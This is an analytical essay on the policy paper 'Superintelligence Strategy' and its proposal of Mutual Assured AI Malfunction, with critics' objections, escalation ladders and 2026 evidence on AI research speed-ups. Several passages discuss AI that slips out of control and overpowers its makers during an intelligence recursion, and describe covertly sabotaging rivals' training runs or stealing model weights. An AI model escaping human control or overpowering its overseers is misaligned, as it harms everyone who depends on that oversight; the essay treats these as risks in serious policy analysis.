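# "Superintelligence Strategy" and the proposal to deter a US–China race to superintelligence

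## The paper and the strategies it argues against

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is a policy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang on how states should handle the race to build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that the United States should not run a crash programme to build it first, because rivals would sabotage the programme. Since every state is vulnerable to such sabotage, they think the threat of it can work as a deterrent. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

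The paper appeared in March 2025. Hendrycks was then director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. In June 2025 Wang became the first chief AI officer at Meta, where he runs Superintelligence Labs, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026). Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo*. Hendrycks and colleagues had written that large corporations were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects", and Wang now runs such an effort at Meta. In November 2026 he wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over AI that improves itself without limits.

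The paper has a standard version and a longer expert version on the preprint server arXiv. In *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the Center for AI Safety recommended the expert version to people who work on policy. A short TIME article for the general public by the same authors, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, is built around a thought experiment in which Beijing is about to reach superintelligence first. Washington might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacentres, whether or not it thought China could control the result. Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would presumably reason the same way about an American project.

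### Terms from nuclear strategy

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither of two nuclear powers attacks, because the other could still destroy it in return. This requires each to have a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find provide this ability. A country whose whole arsenal sits on a few known airfields may lack it, and so has a reason to fire first in a crisis. Missile defences can also weaken deterrence, because a state that can shoot down the missiles that survive its attack has less to fear from attacking. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which Hendrycks and colleagues take as a precedent for rivals agreeing to stay vulnerable.

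Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Denial makes an act likely to fail, for example with shore batteries that would sink an invasion fleet. Punishment threatens further harm even if the act succeeds, such as bombing the invader's capital. MAIM allows both denial, by wrecking a rival's AI project before it finishes, and punishment, by threatening the rival's other assets. Both need a red line, an act that the deterring state says or implies will trigger its response. The line is of little use unless both sides can tell when someone has crossed it.

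### No restrictions, or a voluntary halt

Hendrycks and colleagues reject three existing strategies. One is a hands-off strategy they nickname "YOLO". They name no one who holds this view, but by their account its supporters want the US government to impose no requirements on AI companies, not even tests of whether a model could help someone build weapons, because they think rules would slow innovation and let China win. The supporters also oppose export controls on AI chips, which they think would concentrate power. They want American companies to keep publishing model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough hardware can use to run the model. Their case depends on the empirical claim that AI helps defenders more than attackers.

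"Superintelligence Strategy" dismisses the hands-off view as neither credible nor coherent in a single sentence that offers little argument. Its reasons come earlier, in the discussion of terrorism. An engineered pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a cure. Power grids and waterworks often run software that has gone unpatched for years, because the operator cannot stop the system or the supplier has gone out of business. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is better protected. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the nickname suggests, and concerns whether defenders can repair the most dangerous targets quickly enough.

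The best-known call for a moratorium was an open letter of March 2023, which asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Other proposals would halt development later, once tests show that a model has a hazardous capability such as hacking or operating on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that armies want exactly these capabilities. They argue that without verification, meaning ways to check that other states keep to declared limits, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. They also argue that states will break treaties that are not backed by "the threat of force."

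Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had reached the same conclusion about force two years earlier. In the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) declined to sign the open letter because it asked for too little. He wanted an international ban on large training runs, and told governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed states should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that is necessary to prevent such runs. The objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* to a *voluntary* moratorium therefore does not apply to his proposal. He differs from Hendrycks and colleagues on the purpose of force. He would use it to uphold a ban that states had agreed on, whereas under MAIM each state acts for its own safety and no treaty is required.

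### A state project to win the race

*Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, made the fullest case for an American lead. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI, released it on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024) and launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) alongside it (The New Atlantis, *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*).

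His argument starts from the Gulf War. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he puts the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that if superintelligence packs a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive. He thinks this would be true even against nuclear powers, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable launchers. He also thinks China could compete, because in ten years it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and it could steal the algorithms.

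Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead for safety. He argued that a two-year lead would give a country time to spend six months checking that its systems were under control, which a two-month lead would not. He had little hope for treaties. Cheating on Cold War arms control gained little because each side kept thousands of warheads, but if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, the temptation to cheat is overwhelming. He preferred that the United States win first and then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

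In "IV. The Project", a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He imagined something like defence contracting, with the leading labs merging more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. The project would have to protect its datacentres from sabotage "or outright attack", he wrote, because states falling behind would have a big incentive to disable the leader's computers before the lead became permanent. This is very nearly the premise of MAIM, but Aschenbrenner took it as a reason to build up a lead and guard it well, rather than as a reason not to try, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

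Two years on, Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner's essay is more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that Washington loosened chip export controls where Aschenbrenner had expected a security clampdown. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps bring that contest about.

The idea had official backing within six months. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it, put an AGI project first among the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and datacentre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the top priority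 in the system that decides whose orders suppliers must fill first. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter complained the same day that the recommendation rested on "threadbare evidence".

Two commissioners defended it in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Michael Kuiken said the United States had to move first and should expect China to surprise it. When asked about humans losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that there were risks to confront along the way. This doesn't really answer the question, because it matters much less which government built the system if nobody can control it.

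"Superintelligence Strategy" responds by describing how the project would work in practice. The US government would fill a desert compound with chips and top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals. The site would be visible to satellites and within range of missiles. China would be alarmed because the Americans might either lose control of what they build, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate terms. Waiting would be a bad choice for China in both cases. The paper notes that the idea of preventive attack has a precedent, since American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

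The compound is partly an invention of *Superintelligence Strategy*. The Commission proposed contracts with companies and did not mention a single site or a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that one state could impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. Its stated goal was "U.S. AGI leadership". Still, it defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, and a Chinese planner who read that alongside the words "Manhattan Project" might not be reassured by these differences. Spreading the work over company sites would not obviously make it safer either. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which takes the case for a national project seriously, judges that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs.

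### Why racing may defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues against a race using the same assumptions that motivate it. It assumes, without argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned mainly with survival. Unless both assumptions hold, there is no reason to race. But a rival that shares these beliefs will see the American project as a threat to its survival, and may risk a limited strike before the project is finished.

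The United States could avoid an attack if its rival had not grasped what superintelligence means, but then it would have nobody to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but datacentres of that size are hard to hide. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but that implies a close race, without the safety margin that Aschenbrenner wanted. Even a project that escaped attack would be dangerous. An AI able to overpower every foreign military could also overpower its maker if it got out of control, and it would have such an advantage only if its abilities had grown very fast, which is when control is hardest. If the AI stayed under control, the few people in command could use it to overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

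Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other holds back too, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 each if both race; if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the chance that the rival holds back is p, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is the better choice whenever p is above one in nine. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still give a state enough confidence to hold back.

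The argument depends heavily on that 2. A government that expects to control its superintelligence and come out on top will value racing alone at far more than 10, which puts it back in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give reasons for a low number, but officials would have to believe in dangers that nobody has yet seen. Even a government that fears the technology may build it if it doesn't trust its rival. In their own example, the United States goes ahead when it sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of its system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States abstains. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, have since made a related game-theoretic case that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

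Katzke and Futerman would rely on a verified treaty, which they expect to need little enforcement. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage and expect states to accept inspections later to make an attack less likely.

### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

Hendrycks and colleagues call their alternative the Multipolar Strategy. Its first part, deterrence, is aimed at rival states. Any government that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect others to disable its project. Deterrence is also meant to reduce the risk of losing control of AI by discouraging states from starting an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous research in which many AIs design the next generation. Nonproliferation is aimed at terrorists and small pariah states. Threats may not deter them, so the great powers must keep them from getting the means to do harm. Competitiveness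 addresses the slower danger that a country will fall behind in economic and military strength while the standoff lasts.

The main nonproliferation tool is to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names each buyer, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would check that the chips are in their recorded locations. The chips could also estimate their own location by measuring signal delays to known landmarks, and shut down if they were in the wrong country. Developers would also have to guard model weights against hackers and insiders, because a thief who copies the weights gets the finished system without paying to train it. The leading example of a competitiveness measure is making chips in the United States, which depends on Taiwan for its AI chips and could lose that supply if the island were invaded.

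## How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is meant to work

The case for MAIM starts with a government that learns a rival is close to superintelligence. Like China in the desert compound example, that government is in danger whether or not the rival can control what it builds, so Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that it will try to stop the project before it succeeds. They also think AI projects are easy to disrupt, so a rival that expects this response should see little point in trying to build superintelligence.

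### Why other states would act

If the rival keeps control, its main advantage would be the pace of its military research, which would let it field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could wreck an enemy's infrastructure by cyberattack or overwhelm its army with drones, but the enemy's nuclear missiles would still deter an all-out attack. A strategic monopoly would remove that deterrent too, for example through an effective missile defence. Promises of good behaviour would do little to reassure rivals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety point out that American assurances would not comfort Russia.

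If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, including the rival's own allies. Hendrycks and colleagues think a full-speed intelligence recursion would probably end this way under present safeguards, and that governments might run the risk anyway. Some people in the Cold War preferred nuclear war to defeat ("Better dead than Red"), and officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control for similar reasons.

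This is the strongest part of the argument, because a state doesn't have to work out which danger is more likely. A Chinese planner who thinks the Americans are well-meaning but careless has as much reason to stop them as one who thinks they are competent and hostile.

It is less certain that a government would act on that reason. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) doubt that leaders will be confident enough about AI's power to risk a war over it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, even when little is at stake. That is a good reason to expect the preparations, but ordering the attack is a much bigger decision, which a head of government would have to make.

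"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that AI projects are easy to disrupt because they are large and poorly secured. The biggest datacentres hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off too much heat to hide easily. Nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The owner would struggle to add chips later, and a rival could interfere during construction. The site would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

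Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if even one capable rival finds the risk unacceptable, so the builder has to reassure the most nervous of them. In their view, governments need only recognise that they are in this position for deterrence to work.

### Intelligence recursion

Only some advances in AI would justify sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an intelligence recursion. In their example, a company builds one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, then runs 10,000 copies. In theory, the copies would do the work of a million researchers who never stop working.

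"Superintelligence Strategy" gives an example in which AI research speeds up tenfold overall, fitting a decade of development into a year. It does not claim that research would go a million times faster. The lower figure makes sense because researchers also need computers for their experiments, and adding researchers does not add computers. Even a tenfold speed-up could be too fast for the people who are supposed to supervise the research. If the improvements kept coming, the recursion could end in superintelligence.

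A tenfold speedup could also make a small lead decisive. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another and starts a recursion at ten times the old speed, while the other continues as before. After one month the leader has made ten months of progress and the follower one, so the gap has grown from six months to fifteen. After six months the follower reaches the point where the leader started the recursion. By then the leader has made 60 months of progress, which puts it five years ahead at the old speed. If the follower now starts an equally fast recursion, it stays five years behind until progress slows.

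The size of the gap depends on the multiplier. If progress becomes twice as fast, the same six-month lag amounts to a year's work at the old pace, which a rival might find worrying but bearable.

### Whether any state would gain a decisive lead

Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons to doubt that superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest. First, there may be no sudden jump in capabilities. From 2022 to 2025, they write, progress came at a digestible pace and China stayed only about six months behind the United States. Second, China could probably steal the weights of the best American models if it tried. Third, a country behind in AI could still protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate.

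A reply posted under their article defends the paper, arguing that the danger to a state comes from the gap in capability rather than the gap in time. A six-month gap matters little while both sides move slowly, but may matter a great deal once one of them speeds up. Hendrycks and Khoja make the same point in their essay.

This answers the first doubt only if a recursion produces a large speed-up, and the record from 2022 to 2025 cannot show whether it would. According to the reply, stealing weights is arguably a maiming attack in itself, since it narrows the gap. But stolen weights would go out of date quickly in a recursion. If progress were ten times faster, a month-old copy would be behind by ten months of progress at the old speed. The thief would also need enough chips to run thousands of copies.

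The arithmetic does not resolve the point about nuclear forces, because five years of progress in AI research would not produce five years' worth of sensors, interceptors and ships. A country with far better AI might know how to find every enemy submarine long before it had the equipment to do so. A fair reply is that a nuclear power would not want to stake its survival on that delay. Still, the delay would give that power time to respond and a reason not to start with an attack.

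MAIM also depends on the recursion being fast enough to frighten other states but slow enough for them to interrupt. David Abecassis, another critic, has argued that the recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

### What the 2026 data say about speed

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some evidence on the pace of AI progress. His paper *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first stage of building the model, in which it learns to predict text. Pachocki hoped that AI companies could use pretraining loss to set shared safety standards.

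*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Loss covers only pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so this does not show that AI progress is running at seven times its old speed, which would be close to the tenfold figure in *Superintelligence Strategy*. After pretraining, companies train their models further by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for doing tasks well, and much of the recent progress has come from that stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining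 loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Models can therefore improve a lot without a change in loss, and a fall in loss cannot be converted into years of progress at a fixed rate.

Broader measures of capability show no matching break in early 2026, according to a later METR note reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The note also gives a wider range for the acceleration, from four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that OpenAI's test sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though the post expresses doubt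 about this.

The cause is also uncertain. Forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the curve shows a company catching up, and AI contributed little to the rise. The data also come from one American company, so they cannot show whether the United States is pulling away from China.

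METR's study of Anthropic bears more directly on recursion, because it asked how much AI was speeding up AI research there. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes from the study that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and that METR guessed AI was the main reason. Growth in training compute had not sped up, which counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. Davidson still thinks a shortage of compute could cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

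Anthropic's doubling is well short of tenfold, but people were still in charge of the research. The evidence makes a strong recursion more plausible than it was when *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, though it does not establish the multiplier that a decisive lead depends on.

### The escalation ladder

A state that wanted to stop a recursion could start with measures less drastic than missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder, in which each step is more visible and more destructive than the one before.

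The mildest step is espionage against AI developers, their staff and their facilities. It does no damage, but a state needs it to know whether there is anything to stop. Covert sabotage comes next. The attacker steals a model or quietly interferes with its training, so that the project falls behind or the finished system performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which makes sabotage harder to recognise.

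Overt cyberattacks are the next step up, disabling a datacentre or its power supply in a way the victim can't miss. Physical attacks on the same targets come after that, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary. The highest step is broader hostilities, meaning attacks on many datacentres at once or threats against targets unrelated to AI. Those threats move MAIM from denial to punishment.

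Hendrycks and Khoja think the lower rungs would be useful even against a government determined to go ahead. Each step would show it that others were becoming more alarmed and were willing to go further. It would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research. If rivals tied their gravest threats to recursion, it might also choose a less threatening way to develop AI. And if it ignored these warnings and fortified its project, other states would know how determined it was.

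Covert sabotage is the weak point. It may delay a project, but it does not warn a victim who blames the failure on bad luck. States would have to tell each other in advance that they were prepared to carry out sabotage, or escalate to actions the other side could see.

### Pre-emption, not retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM in detail with mutual assured destruction, which its name echoes. They list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work: a nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, the victim can see it coming, the victim knows who launched it, the victim's own weapons will survive, those weapons will get through, nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. They find that AI sabotage fails or may fail to meet each condition.

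Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state needs no second strike under MAIM, because it interrupts a project that it regards as an imminent threat before it has been attacked. They also argue that the builder doesn't need to know who sabotaged its project, since the prospect of failure is a deterrent whoever causes it. The reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article clarifies that MAIM concerns attacks *on* AI projects, not attacks by AIs.

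This removes the conditions about surviving an attack and striking back, but does less to address the others. A pre-emptive attack still has to succeed, and the attacker still has to see the project in time and recognise it as dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja concede in their online reply that limited visibility and doubts about whether sabotage will work make MAIM less stable than MAD. Attribution may also matter more than they allow, because a government cannot tell whose terms it has to meet if it does not know who is sabotaging its training runs.

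"Superintelligence Strategy" compares Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison fits the structure well, but it is not an encouraging example of deterrence, because successful deterrence would have made it unnecessary for the United States to bomb Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

As Hendrycks and Khoja describe it, MAIM would have to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states could reach a verifiable agreement. That is an easier task than nuclear deterrence, which has to hold for as long as the weapons exist.

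### Keeping the standoff stable

Wildeford and Delaney complain that they can't tell whether MAIM is a prediction of what states will do or advice about what they should do. It is both, according to the reply posted under their article, which admits that "Superintelligence Strategy" could have been clearer. As a description, MAIM means that large AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage and that rivals have a motive to sabotage them. The recommendation is that states should keep their projects vulnerable as technology changes, even if they could one day hide or protect them.

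States might be able to sabotage each other's AI projects and still be unwise to base a security policy on that ability. The policy might also be sound but fail because governments do not behave as the description of MAIM assumes. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls MAIM the "default regime" but does not expect it to remain stable without effort, and proposes several measures to keep sabotage from turning into war.

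"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes publicising the escalation ladder, among other measures. If each side knows what the other is prepared to do and why, it is less likely to mistake a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war. The paper also wants each side to know that the other has this knowledge. It adds that the ladder only works among governments that weigh consequences, which gives the great powers another reason to stop smugglers from supplying AI chips to rogue regimes.

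"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes that states build large datacentres far from cities. Bombing one would then kill fewer people, and the victim would be under less pressure to hit back at a city. The nuclear powers put missile silos in remote places for the same reason.

The advice against fortifying AI projects is harder to accept. It follows the logic of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, with a bunker around a datacentre in place of a missile shield. If one side began fortifying its project, the other might attack while it could still stop it. Even rumours of fortification could cause alarm, so Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings against it. The online reply goes further and suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage a large underground datacentre during construction.

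The same reasoning extends to computer security. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend protection that would stop well-financed terrorists, but not the higher standard needed to stop the most determined efforts of the most capable states. This is consistent with MAIM, since foreign agencies could not stop a lab they could not penetrate. But accepting that vulnerability would be hard for a company whose most valuable property is on its computers, or for a government that regards the company as a national asset.

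Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a datacentre that runs ordinary consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand inspections. They cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. They also suggest that the inspector might be an AI, which would examine code on site and report only whether the facility was complying, whereas a human inspector might pass on secrets. They describe this idea as speculative.

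The last proposal is a joint off-switch, which would let several states disable a project together, unlike sabotage, which one state can carry out alone. Hendrycks and colleagues mention it only briefly when discussing MAIM and give no design there. Elsewhere they describe chips that stop working unless an outside authority keeps renewing their permission to run. If several governments jointly controlled that authority, such chips could perhaps serve as the switch.

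### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They expect states to tire of it, because a government that wants the benefits of more capable AI will have to convince its rivals not to attack. It could do so by allowing inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason, and that the danger of sabotage gives them one. Agreements that states could verify and enforce would gradually replace spying and threats.

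Meanwhile, existing AI would make countries richer, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that shared prosperity would ease relations between them. Eventually the great powers would begin an intelligence recursion together, leading to the same technology that MAIM exists to prevent. They would proceed slowly, under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits.

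Joint control would address the fear that one country will dominate the others. It would not by itself make the AI controllable, and the plan gives little detail on how to control it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can run repeated large-scale tests of the later stages of an intelligence recursion without risking disaster, so extra years of waiting might not teach the supervisors what they most need to know. They also propose a very strict risk limit, close to that of the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The Manhattan Project's scientists could calculate that risk before the test, but no one has a comparable calculation for an intelligence recursion. The supervising governments would have to agree on one, or on a substitute, before they could begin.

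## Whether a rival's project can be seen and stopped in time

A government cannot interrupt a project it has not noticed, and noticing one is of little use if the attack leaves it running. David Abecassis took up both problems in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. The rival cannot carry out the unwanted act without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
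3. The deterring state can communicate clearly where the line is.
4. The rival believes that the deterring state is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that the deterring state is willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the rival could gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account when it decides.

The first four depend mostly on what spies can see and what weapons can do. Abecassis illustrates his framework with American efforts to deter an invasion of Taiwan, where the red line poses few problems. China cannot conquer the island without invading it, satellites would show the fleet assembling, and everybody knows Washington wants to prevent an invasion, even though it is deliberately vague about how it would respond. Such a distinct act is much harder to find in AI research.

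### A late and gradual threshold

Hendrycks's example of a red line is an intelligence recursion, in which AIs do the research that improves AI. Abecassis objects that this is almost the latest point at which a state could react. Ordinary software development is an accepted use of AI, and AIs that do it well could switch to AI research without any new construction that a satellite could photograph. If the recursion makes AI research ten times faster, and a rival needs three months to detect it, confirm it and decide to attack, the project will by then have made as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old speed.

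Hendrycks and Khoja rely on their estimate that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. If it took a year, the rival in this example would still have nine months to act, but if it took ten weeks, the attack would come too late. Their answer holds for most of the range they give, but that range comes from projections of something that has never happened. They also allow that a recursion could be quicker, and suggest that better transparency would let states enforce earlier red lines.

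I would not call lateness the main difficulty, though.

Gradual progress is a bigger problem, because it makes deterrence harder however long a recursion takes. Strategists call advancing in steps too small to justify a response "salami slicing". Abecassis thinks AI lends itself to this, as do Wildeford and Delaney. "Superintelligence Strategy" defines a recursion as requiring *fully* autonomous research. People were still in charge at Anthropic in October 2026, when progress there had roughly doubled in speed. If progress reaches three and then five times its original speed while staff still approve each experiment, the company will never have started a recursion under that definition. A Chinese government that had tolerated a doubling would struggle to justify sabotage over a tripling.

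A state could instead set the threshold at a certain degree of automation in AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research is done by AI, which would allow a numerical threshold. But any number would be somewhat arbitrary because automation increases gradually, and a foreign government would depend on the company's own figures to know when the company had reached it.

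Abecassis also considers moving the line back, to the abilities that would make a recursion possible. But AI abilities tend to improve together, so a company that only wants a better programming model will probably also get one that is better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be even at a narrow task, such as finding software vulnerabilities, and the model may improve considerably after they have tested it. A foreign government would have to make the same predictions from outside the company.

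### Vague lines and early warnings

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that depend on vague words like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja want states to start with somewhat vague red lines and clarify them in ongoing talks.

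These examples show that a government can leave its threshold vague and still deter, which addresses much of the worry about communicating the line. They don't show that a rival could tell when the line had been crossed. A country notices when its power grid goes down, and a court hears evidence about what the defendant did, but a recursion inside a company's datacentre might not be obvious to anybody abroad.

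Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that if talks fail, a state can use early escalation to signal that its rival has crossed a line. This is a better answer to salami slicing than any single threshold, since the state can match the scale of its sabotage to the size of each step. But a state that escalates early acts on weaker evidence, so it will more often sabotage a project that posed no threat.

Inspections would improve the evidence, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat depends on a red line that the state can monitor, and monitoring it requires the inspections that the threat was supposed to secure. He thinks a state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, though governments have good reason to resist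 such blackmail.

The problem is less circular than he suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with what states can find out for themselves and to develop into inspections later. A state whose spies learn a little can at least make a limited threat. It could also treat a refusal to admit inspectors as the red line, since a refusal is easy to observe. But that would mean threatening datacentres that might be legitimate, which is close to the way out that Abecassis describes, and it would only work for sites the state already knew about. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how much a government can learn without its rival's help.

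### What a rival can observe

Jason Ross Arnold thinks a state can learn too little about a rival's project. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies too heavily on tracking computing power, chips and datacentres, when new algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less than American frontier models, partly because of better algorithms.

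Arnold has three further worries. A breakthrough may come faster than an intelligence agency can make sense of it. The work is spread over many labs and sites, with at least a dozen companies developing frontier models in the United States alone. An agency placed well enough to judge a rival's progress could also steal the rival's secrets, so the rival has a strong reason to hide its work or spread false information about it.

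Arnold thinks China has the easier task now, because American labs have lax security and an authoritarian government can watch its own people more closely. But Chinese companies publish many of their models, which American analysts can study. If he is right about the overall balance, MAIM would expose American projects to sabotage more than Chinese ones, a drawback for a policy recommended to Washington.

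Arnold describes two ways American monitoring could fail. In one, analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud service. Washington sabotages the project and China retaliates. In the other, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence before anyone tries to stop it.

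Without better information, a state faces a tradeoff between attacking harmless projects and missing dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has 200 large computing projects, ten of which are dangerous. Analysts correctly flag nine of the ten but also flag 19 of the 190 harmless ones, so 19 of their 28 alarms are false. If they require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, the state will attack fewer harmless projects, such as cloud services, but miss more of the dangerous ones.

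The datacentre buildings, at least, seem hard to hide. Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images and public records to study one of China's largest AI datacentres for the research group Epoch AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They used the cooling equipment on the roofs to estimate how much power each building could use. Some buildings had too few cooling towers to house many powerful AI chips. Four others had enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and signs such as water vapour and moving fans suggested that three of them were already running.

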